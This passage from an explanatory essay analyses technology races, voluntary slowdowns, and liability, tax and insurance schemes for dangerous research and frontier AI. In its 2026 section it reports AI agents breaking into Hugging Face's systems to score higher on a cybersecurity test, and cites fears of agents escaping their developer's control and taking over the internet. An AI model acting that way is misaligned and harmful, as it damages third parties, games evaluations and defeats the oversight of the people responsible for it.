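Such mistakes are likely when the danger is new. A homeowner can learn from past floods how high to build a wall, but nobody can test a shelter against a disaster that has never happened. Sellers of protection also benefit from exaggerating how well it works, and buyers who profit from the technology have a reason to believe them.

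Doubt about whether a shield will work has the opposite effect. If the shield will either work perfectly or fail completely, a rich actor in the ten-actor example should buy it when more than 40% confident that it will work, but should prefer the race to the ban only when more than 80% confident. If the actor's confidence falls from 90% to 70%, its expected payoff from the race falls from 1 to −1, so it still buys the shield but now prefers the ban.

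This affects which warnings are likely to persuade a rich actor. If the actor is certain that its shield blocks all harm, its expected payoff from the race is 2 whether each development does a harm of 10 or 1,000, so learning that the technology is more dangerous than it thought gives it no reason to hold back. Evidence that the shield might leak can change its mind, and the size of the harm then matters to the actor because some of it may get through.

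## When well-resourced actors hold back

Wealth and power can also favour restraint. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if one member gains enough from a public good to pay the whole cost alone. For example, a shipping company that owns most of the vessels using a harbour may build a lighthouse even if the local fishermen contribute nothing.

With a dangerous technology, the member with the largest stake bears the largest share of the harm. Suppose that b is 3 and H is 10, as in the ten-actor example, but one actor bears 40% of the harm from every development and the other nine split the rest equally. The large actor would lose 4 to gain 3, so it holds back. Each of the others bears only 0.67 of the harm from its own development, so all nine go ahead, and the large actor loses 36. But it can pay them to hold back. Each would give up 2.33 by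 doing so, so a payment of 2.4 is enough, and the large actor spends 21.6 to avoid a loss of 36. The nine gain too, because each ends up with 2.4 instead of losing 3.

The large actor pays because it would bear a large share of the harm. A rich actor that would bear only a small share could afford the same payments but would have no reason to make them.

### Affording safety and wanting it

An actor with enough money may be able to develop the technology safely instead of giving it up. Suppose it gains 6 from a technology that does a total harm of 10, all of which it can prevent by spending 4. Safe development leaves it with 6 − 4 = 2, and careless development leaves it with 6 − 10s, where s is the share of the harm it bears. It therefore pays for safety only if s exceeds 40%. If it bears one-tenth of the harm, it gets 5 by being careless and 2 by being safe, even though spending 4 would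 spare the group a harm of 10.

More generally, an actor prefers safe to careless development when safety costs less than sH, regardless of the benefit, b. An actor that gains 60 instead of 6 can pay for safety more easily, but it has no stronger motive to do so unless it would also lose those gains in an accident. In the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied, extra resources reduced the danger when there were few firms, but those firms stood to suffer from a catastrophe themselves.

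A self-interested actor often gains more from shielding itself than from making its technology safer. In the previous section, a rich actor could spend 4 on a shield that spared it a loss of 10 when all ten actors developed the technology. Spending the same 4 on safe development would spare it only 1, because the harm from the other nine would still reach it. With a complete shield, its harm share is zero, so it gains nothing from making its own technology safer.

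A company has a reason to be careful if its customers would leave after an accident. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, who suggests judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and avoid crashes. He observes that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. An airline that crashes a plane loses passengers, so it bears more of the harm than a company whose customers stay.

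### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

A developer has the largest stake in preventing a disaster when that disaster would destroy its own business. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking firms facing this risk would slow down without government intervention. In the model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

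At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is full speed. Its *capability* is the total progress it has made. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. Their progress sets a *safety threshold*, the highest capability that carries no risk. If the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a *hazard*, a chance of disaster per unit of time, which may grow with the distance above the threshold. Even if that firm then pauses, its existing technology remains hazardous until safety catches up.

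A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own progress and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Under the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed, so their profits grow at the rate α − β until a disaster occurs. Under the *pacing profile*, two firms that are level at the safety threshold advance only as fast as safety does. Their profits grow more slowly, at the rate g(α − β), but they run no risk.

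For two such firms, pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as the actual race, in which the hazard may rise. The right side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. Suppose g is 0.5, α − β is 0.04 and time is in years. Profits grow by 4% a year if the firms race and 2% if they pace, so pacing is worth more once the effective hazard exceeds 2% a year.

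Both firms may still fail to pace even though they prefer it. A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing. This firm gives up more growth than it would if both slowed down, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the second cutoff is 5% a year. The table applies the model's formulas to these numbers, with a constant hazard above the threshold and future profits discounted at 10% a year. The values are multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

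| Hazard of racing, per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which profiles are equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | Pacing only |

Below the first cutoff, an understanding to pace forever would fail because a firm that broke it by racing would face the same danger as in a joint race but a weaker competitor. Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice to pace or race. Above the second cutoff, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

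The firms in this calculation care only about their own profits. They race when the risk of disaster is 1% a year, which adds up to 18% over 20 years. People who receive none of the profits might find that risk unacceptable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered losses to society.

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive, because firms that stay at the threshold give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2.5%. In Gan's model of three laboratories, however, better safety research led racing laboratories to speed up, which cancelled part of its benefit. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium also speed up when safety research does, but they run no extra risk because they stay at the threshold. Greater patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows during a race, because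 patient firms give more weight to later dangers.

### Why a leader may pause

In Polborn's race, a player that was more careful than its rival protected nobody, because the rival's less safe technology already exposed everyone to the danger. A firm has more influence while it leads, because it alone determines how far capability exceeds the safety threshold, so pausing reduces the risk to its own profits.

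Under the pacing profile, the firm behind races to catch up, and the leader decides how long to keep its lead. The leader may pause at once, or it may race a little further, collect the extra profits from a larger lead, and then pause until safety or its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to the hazard for too long.

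The leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts at the safety threshold with a small lead, and the hazard is between the two cutoffs. Slowing down brings permanent safety if the rival will pace after catching up, but if the rival will keep racing, the leader gets only a short period of safety and loses its lead. In the second case, slowing down until the rival catches up and then resuming the race is worth 1.5% less to the leader than racing throughout, so it does not slow down.

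Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the understanding. This threat was not credible in the ten-actor example, because the nine actors would have hurt themselves by carrying it out. It is credible between Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, because a firm does best to race when its rival is racing.

Some states may also have reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the view that powerful states should race to build artificial general intelligence. They represent the situation, as that view sees it, as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. They think the view's proponents underestimate the dangers of racing, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive war, and overestimate the chance that the winner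 could dominate everyone else. If correcting these errors lowers the payoff from racing alone below 3, a state does better to hold back when its rival does, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, partly because a state can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation or deterrence. Their argument therefore depends on both the size of the danger and how confident each government can be that the other will race.

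### Hidden progress

A firm can break an understanding more easily if its rival cannot see what it is doing. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a technology and deploying it. During the lag, the technology earns nothing, endangers nobody and remains invisible to the rival.

Suppose one firm secretly races while its rival paces at a fraction g of full speed. If the rival takes time L to find out, the racing firm builds a lead of (1 − g)L. With g = 0.5 and a lag of one year, the lead is six months of progress at full speed. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up if both go at full speed.

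Below the first cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the second it can survive a lag of any length. Between the two, with a constant hazard, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers in the table, the longest lag it can survive is about 4.8 years when the hazard is 3% a year, but only five months when it is 2.1%. At every lag, it also remains an equilibrium for both firms to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research and reveal its progress.

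Transparency can make a race more dangerous. In the formal model of *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, revealing rivals' capabilities lowers the risk of disaster if states discover that they are far apart, but raises it if they discover that they are close. In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew they were almost equal took hardly any precautions. Evidence of a rival's progress helps the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they can use it to enforce an existing understanding. Without such an understanding, the same evidence might persuade a firm that it has to hurry.

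If firms shared their discoveries as well as their progress, none could build a lead. Gan calculates that three laboratories would slow to the pace a common rule would set if each published its capability findings immediately. Each would bear all the risk its own research added, because its discoveries would advance every laboratory. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

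### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

For example, suppose that winning the race instead of losing it is worth 100 to each side, and that the laggard's research pays for itself, so it will race unless it gets a deal. The leader can offer knowledge worth 20 to the laggard, but would lose 10 in advantage by sharing it. If the laggard has a 30% chance of winning, racing is worth 30 to it, so it turns down the offer. If its chance is only 5%, the leader's expected loss from the race is 5, so the leader won't give up 10 to prevent it. A deal suits both sides when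 the laggard's chance is between 10% and 20%.

The leader is more willing to deal if the laggard's research is dangerous. If accidents from that research would also reduce the leader's payoff by 6, the leader would make the offer to any laggard with more than a 4% chance of winning. Higher stakes can also make the leader more willing. If winning were worth only 15, the leader would not make the offer unless the competitor had at least a 67% chance of winning, and so was not really a laggard.

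Money may fail to keep a laggard from racing where sharing knowledge would work. The leader keeps pulling ahead while it pays, and once the laggard is no longer a threat, the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race while it still has a chance. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. The payments in the opening example do not have this weakness, because any of the nine actors could start developing the technology at any time.

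Stafford and Trager's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps carry out a bargain of this kind. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and, in return, get access to civilian nuclear technology.

According to Stafford and Trager, the bargain does not need perfect monitoring by either side, because a laggard that is getting useful knowledge for free may have too much to lose by cheating. But the same knowledge can help a state that wants the forbidden technology. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, made its 1974 nuclear explosive with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

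### When a laggard takes more risk

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lagging firm can hurry without endangering anyone, because only the most capable technology is hazardous. In reality, a laggard may cause a disaster by deploying something it does not yet understand. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that whether states would take that risk depends on how hostile the competitors are and how capable the laggard is.

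Suppose the laggard counts a disaster as a loss of 100 and losing the race as a loss of 60. If it waits until it understands the technology, it has a 5% chance of winning and causes no disaster, so its expected loss is 57. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing. Its expected loss is then 40, so it deploys now.

The laggard would wait if losing mattered less to it. With the harm from losing set at 10, its expected loss is 9.5 if it waits and 15 if it gambles. It would also wait if it were much less capable. With the harm from losing back at 60 and only an 8% chance of winning by deploying now, its expected loss is 57 if it waits and 59.2 if it gambles. The most dangerous laggard is therefore hostile to the leader and just capable enough to win by cutting corners.

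A leader that pauses to let its rival catch up can lower or raise the shared risk. Stafford and colleagues find that when hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer has to take the risk of using the dangerous technology. When hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids the technology until it catches up, so closing the gap can increase the danger. Before pausing for this purpose, a leader needs to know how high hostility is and how capable its rival is.

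Safety improvements can also increase the risk of disaster. In the example where losing costs 10, the laggard waits because a hasty deployment has a 10% chance of disaster. Suppose researchers reduce that chance to 3%, and the laggard's chance of losing if it deploys rises to 57%. The expected loss from deploying falls to 8.7, which is less than the 9.5 from waiting, so the laggard deploys. The chance that it causes a disaster rises from zero to 3%. Stafford and colleagues expect this kind of response when competitors are not yet using the riskiest versions of a technology. If competitors are already using those versions, making them safer is more likely to help.

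### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement about AI systems that automate AI research. They warned that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control them, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

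*Pacing the Frontier* committed none of its signatories to slowing down. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge of the possible need for coordination, and wanted laboratories themselves to start designing the mechanisms. Common knowledge can help in a stag hunt, where each player needs to know that the others would also hold back. By September, the statement had 1,386 signatories. One of them, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, warned that a slowdown would work only if it was international.

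OpenAI paused its model training for a time that summer after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause fits the idea that a leading firm may stop when it sees a danger to itself. But a company might also halt work to repair a security failure and then return to its old speed.

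Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were among those calling for a slowdown. Huamani and Chan noted that leading AI companies could slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on cooperation and, to some extent, on regulation. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles. OpenAI postponed its planned share sale beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work. The delay may have cost it money but did not limit its research.

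In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the most detailed of these proposals. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could escape its developer's control. He feared that more capable agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

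Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not restrict how fast it develops AI. He also said that pacing does not mean halting the training of models.

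The first step resembles Fudenberg and Koh's remedy for hidden progress, but its effect depends on what the evaluators may reveal. Amodei wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models behave as intended. They would shorten the lag only if they also told rivals, directly or through a regulator, that a company was advancing faster than it had promised. At the time, the company had made no promise about its speed.

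The second step faces a legal obstacle because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to limit their output. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about these rules discourages companies from cooperating on safety. It cites one leading developer's statement that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A law or an official exemption could remove that uncertainty, but White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* described policymakers' reactions to Amodei's essay as mixed.

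Firms between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs are willing to pace if their rivals will, so one would expect them to make conditional promises. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a limit on everyone and keep racing without one. The two kinds of firm would behave differently only after companies could verify one another's speed. Firms between the cutoffs would then keep to an informal understanding, while firms in a prisoner's dilemma would need penalties.

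### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the calls for a slowdown, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Gan describes the four layers of checks that each agreed to introduce:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats;
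2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of its board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text leaves open turning the commitments into law. It does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI. In Gan's model, it therefore does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by speeding up. A voluntary pledge to limit speed would not hold in the model either, and restraint by a single laboratory reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

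The audits may still reduce the danger at a given speed. An auditor can find a fault that the company missed, or make careless work harder to hide from its board and customers. Gan's model does not represent the audits, so it cannot measure these effects. If the audits mainly made safety research more productive, the racing laboratories would speed up and lose roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit. The auditors could also help rivals trust one another, but the companies do not have to publish the results.

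The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Gan notes that these meetings may raise competition-law concerns, even though the commitments cover safety controls and not the speed of development. A law that only made the four layers compulsory would still let each company decide how fast to develop.

### Mirror life

Some biologists have gone further and given up research towards creating *mirror life*. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. Mirror organisms would be made from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and could spread widely because few natural enemies could attack them.

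The scientists called on researchers not to create mirror cells, and on funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that the cells would be safe. They expected making one to take at least ten years. Some had been working towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who abandoned her project after studying the risks.

These researchers gave up relatively little by holding back. They lost an interesting project and perhaps some grants and recognition, but nobody was selling mirror bacteria or expected them to bring military dominance. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without living mirror cells. The scientists therefore did not ask to end research on the molecules, so most of the likely medical benefits remained available.

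The researchers also had no obvious way to protect themselves. A biologist who valued the project at 3 and her own life at 1,000 would stop once she believed that her work added more than a 0.3% chance of killing her, even if she cared about nobody else. A developer that expected a benefit of 300 and valued its survival at the same 1,000 would continue until the added risk reached 30%. If both put the added risk at 10%, the biologist would stop and the developer would continue.

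The appeal came before companies or governments had invested heavily in the technology, so few people had a reason to oppose it. It remains voluntary, and it could fail if one capable laboratory became convinced its own version was safe. The private benefit could also grow. Adamala and her colleagues had no commercial reason to make mirror bacteria, but a drug company would have one if it learned how to use them to produce valuable mirror molecules cheaply.

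## Making developers pay for the harm

In the base model, an actor weighs its benefit against its own share of the harm and ignores the harm to everyone else. Economists have traditionally proposed charging the actor for the harm it ignores and letting it go ahead if it is willing to pay. This charge is called a *Pigouvian* tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou.

In the ten-actor example, each development harms the other nine actors by 9 in total. If the government charges 9, an actor with a benefit of 3 ends at 3 − 1 − 9 = −7, so it holds back. An actor with a benefit of 12 ends at 2, so it goes ahead, and nobody loses if the government passes the 9 on to the other actors. A ban would have stopped both actors. A charge equal to the external harm, (1 − s)H, stops an actor whenever b is less than H, which is when the group would lose.

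The charge also deters an actor that has shielded itself from the harm, because shielding does not reduce what the actor owes. The rich actors who could escape the harm for 4 would still have to pay 9 for a benefit of 6, so they would hold back too.

### Tax, liability and insurance

A government can tax the developer before any harm occurs. It can also rely on *liability*, under which a court makes the developer compensate victims afterwards. Or it can require the developer to buy insurance that will pay the victims.

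These policies have different effects when the harm is unlikely but large. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, of which the developer would suffer 100 and other people 900. The expected harm is still 1 to the developer and 9 to the others. The table compares two developers that would each gain 3, one with assets of 100 and the other with 900.

| Policy | Developer with assets of 100 | Developer with assets of 900 |
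|---|---|---|
| No charge | 3 − 1 = 2, develops | 3 − 1 = 2, develops |
| Tax of 9, paid in advance | 3 − 1 − 9 = −7, holds back | 3 − 1 − 9 = −7, holds back |
| Liability | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, develops | 3 − 1 − 9 = −7, holds back |
| Compulsory insurance at a premium of 9 | 3 − 1 − 9 = −7, holds back | 3 − 1 − 9 = −7, holds back |

Under liability, the poorer developer can lose no more than the 100 it owns, so it expects to pay at most 1. In this example, any developer with assets below 200 goes ahead. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court orders "judgment-proof", and the economist Steven Shavell analysed the resulting lack of care in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

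Liability deters rich developers more than poor ones because a court can take more from them, even if they can shield themselves from the harm itself. But a rich developer can try to become judgment-proof by moving a dangerous project into a subsidiary that owns very little.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this problem, including one on drilling in which compulsory insurance helped. A firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it would not buy such insurance voluntarily, because most of the payout would go towards debts it could otherwise escape.

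Insurance creates *moral hazard*, which means that people take less care when someone else will pay for their accidents. Suppose the developer can cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% by spending 1 on precautions. If the insurer can check whether it has done so, it charges a careful developer 0.9 and a careless one 9. The developer then takes the precautions and ends up with 3 − 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 1. If the insurer assumes that everybody is careful and charges 0.9, the developer does slightly better by skipping the precautions, ending up with 3 − 0.9 − 1 = 1.1.

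The policies also differ in who estimates the danger. Under a tax, officials must estimate the risk in advance, and if they put it at 0.1% instead of 1%, the tax is only 0.9 and both developers go ahead. Under liability, the developer estimates the risk, and it probably knows its technology best. A court needs to know only how much harm occurred. But a developer that honestly underestimates the danger also underestimates what it will have to pay, so liability does little about the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor goes ahead. Insurance adds an estimate by a company that loses money if it is too optimistic, although the insurer that most underestimates the risk will offer the cheapest policy.

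### Harms beyond the reach of a court

No court will award damages after a disaster that kills everyone or destroys the legal system, so liability gives developers no added reason to prevent one. A developer may still be careful because it fears for its own survival.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes larger punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done, for accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose a technology could cause a catastrophe that does 10,000 in harm and stops the courts from working, but is ten times as likely to cause a smaller accident that leaves the courts working. Adding 1,000 to the damages for each smaller accident would make the developer's expected payment cover the catastrophe too. This works only if the developer can pay the extra 1,000 and the smaller accidents have the same causes as the catastrophe. If the technology could cause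 a catastrophe without a smaller accident first, the damages would come too late.

Victims may also be unable to show who harmed them. If they can trace only one harm in five to its source, even the developer with assets of 900 expects to pay 1.8, so it goes ahead. Multiplying the damages by five would restore the incentive to hold back only for a developer with assets of 4,500. Trout observes that liability law works poorly for harms that are spread over many people, appear after a long delay or have no identifiable chain of causes.

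Even when an accident can be traced to its source, those who caused it may pay nothing. In 2007, poorly maintained drainage at a research site caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, at Pirbright in England. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government paid for the compulsory slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and consumers paid more for food.

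### Pricing the risk of pathogen research

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses the Pirbright case to argue that laboratories should pay for the risks they impose. It focuses mainly on gain-of-function research. In 2012, scientists reported making strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with surveillance and vaccines, but critics feared that an accident or deliberate misuse might start a pandemic. The US government stopped funding some of this research and commissioned a study, which quantified the risks but described the benefits only in words.

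To get round this mismatch, Farquhar and colleagues propose that risk experts put a price on the expected harm and add it to the cost of the project. Scientists would then judge, as they do for any grant, whether the research is worth its cost. For example, a project with a budget of $1 million might have a one-in-ten-million chance of starting a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is another $1 million, so the funder would have to decide whether the research is worth $2 million.

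The price is accurate only if the estimate of the risk is accurate. If the chance were one in a million, the charge would be $10 million, and few funders would pay it. Farquhar and colleagues think an uncertain estimate is still better than an unstated guess, because critics can dispute it. Insurers already price other risks that are hard to predict, such as terrorism and cyberattacks.

Under one version of the proposal, laboratories would have to buy liability insurance, because many universities cover their own accidents and could not pay for a catastrophe. Governments might have to make laboratories liable even when nobody has proved negligence, a rule known as *strict liability*. Insurers would have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately and to reward laboratories for better equipment. But even the largest insurers could not pay for a global pandemic, and the market might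 be too small to cover the cost of modelling the risk. The proposal therefore allows a cap on liability and makes regulators responsible for the most extreme risks.

Under the other version, a public body would assess the risk and charge the laboratory in advance. Nobody would have to trace the harm later, so the charge could cover the chance that a terrorist would use published results. This is a large advantage, because the government's study judged misuse to be at least as great a risk as accidents. But researchers and their opponents could pressure the assessors, who would have no profits at stake.

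Either charge could drive dangerous work to countries that don't impose it. Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to prefer staying at leading laboratories, and suggest that journals could ask for proof of insurance before publishing. Neither obstacle would deter a secret weapons programme or a company that never meant to publish. A laboratory might also hide its accidents if reporting them raised its premium, so Farquhar and colleagues propose forbidding such increases or leaving recent accidents out of the assessment.

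### Liability compared with bans

The case against banning a technology is strongest when further research could make it worth having. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models two competing versions of a technology, A and B, either of which may turn out to be harmful. People learn about the harm only by using them. Suppose A is known to do 15 units of harm and is worth 10 to its users now, but further research could raise its value to 20. Using A today would produce a net loss of 5, but using the improved version would produce a net gain of 5.

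A ban on using A removes the reason to improve it. A ban on research is worse, because people keep using the harmful version they already have. A tax of 15 stops people from using A today but still rewards researchers who raise its value to 20. In Gans's model, a tax is therefore at least as good as a ban on use.

In the model, liability does at least as well as a tax because it also covers harms that nobody has confirmed. Suppose B is worth 10 to its users and has a 30% chance of doing a harm of 15. The expected harm is 4.5, so B's true expected value is 5.5. If the government taxes only technologies known to be harmful, users still value B at 10, and too many of them choose it over the improved A. Under liability, users expect that they may have to pay for the harm. Gans assumes that they can lose no more than the 10 they gained, so their expected payment is 30% of 10, or 3, and they value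 B at 7. This is closer to B's true value but still too high, because users are partly judgment-proof and can't be made to pay for the full harm.

Liability's advantage over a tax depends on what governments can tax. The July 2024 version of the paper concluded that liability and similar instruments beat advance restrictions in "most" scenarios. A January 2025 revision changed this to "many" and added a proof that, under certain assumptions about research, a tax equal to the *expected* harm gives the best possible result. In the example, that tax would be 15 on A and 4.5 on B. Gans still ranks liability above a tax on confirmed harms, because he considers it politically difficult to tax a technology on mere suspicion. If a government were willing to tax on suspicion, liability would lose its advantage.

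The case for bans becomes stronger as the harm grows. If A did a harm of 25, even the improved version would be a net loss, so a ban would sacrifice nothing. Liability could fail badly here if users can never lose more than they gained. If the improved A had a 90% chance of doing that harm, its users would expect to pay 0.9 × 20 = 18 for a benefit of 20 and would go ahead, although the expected harm is 22.5. With losses limited in this way, liability will not stop users as long as there is any chance that the technology is harmless.

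### Slowing adoption and limiting it by sector

In Gans's model, using a technology early helps by revealing whether it is harmful. But this is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a new technology that replaces an older one and may later prove dangerous. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, because society can learn about the danger over time and sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to give it up.

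For example, suppose a technology would bring a gain of 5 in its first year but has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 100. If waiting a year would reveal whether the danger is real, then waiting gives up the gain of 5 but avoids an expected loss of 10. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

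A single tax may not be enough in their model because the danger differs between sectors. Suppose a technology is worth 5 each to film studios and electricity companies, but its expected harm to others is 2 when studios use it and 20 when electricity companies do. Any tax low enough for the studios to use the technology would also let the electricity companies use it. The government could set a separate tax for each sector, or let the studios use the technology while electricity companies wait for more evidence.

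The disagreement with Gans is largely about how people learn of the harm and whether they can reverse course. Gans accepts that the case for caution is stronger if research can reveal the harm before anyone uses the technology. His ranking suits a product whose faults appear in ordinary use and whose users can switch to something else, but it is much less reassuring for a product whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

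### Insuring frontier AI

Some of the companies developing the most advanced AI could pay for a large accident. Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid that much themselves, based on mid-2025 figures. OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid it only if investors gave them more money after a disaster, and many smaller developers probably could not pay it.

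Trout was surprised to conclude that being judgment-proof is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for customers, overconfidence and underinvestment in shared safety research matter at least as much. But $20 billion is a limit on insurance, and the harm could be much greater. A catastrophe costing several trillion dollars could exceed the assets of even the richest company, which would make every developer judgment-proof.

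Insurers are unlikely to fill this gap on their own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers have started to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. They normally rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one fault could harm thousands of businesses at once. The technology also changes too quickly for past losses to be a good guide to future ones.

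Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He proposes requiring only the few leading developers to buy insurance against specified catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion each. A developer could not use an insurance company that it alone owns, because it would still bear the risk. The developers would probably have to found a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own together.

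A mutual would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, since all of them would pay for an accident at any one of them. It could inspect its members and fund research that none would pay for alone. But each member would bear only part of the cost of its own accidents, so the mutual would have to charge careless members more. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the idea, although the company did not fund his study.

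The model for such schemes is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs American nuclear power. Private insurers now cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes, in which the government would demand safety measures or premiums in return for its coverage. Farquhar and colleagues are more critical of the nuclear scheme, noting that capping operators' liability can encourage excessive risk and that the companies do not have to set aside their shared contribution in advance.

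Liability limited to that amount would make little difference to a developer whose project could cause far more damage. If a project had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion. With private payments limited to $13.5 billion, the whole industry would expect to pay only $135 million. The government could make up the difference by charging a premium for covering damage above the limit. This would in effect tax expected harm, and it would work even for a catastrophe that left nobody able to claim compensation.

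### When a price is enough

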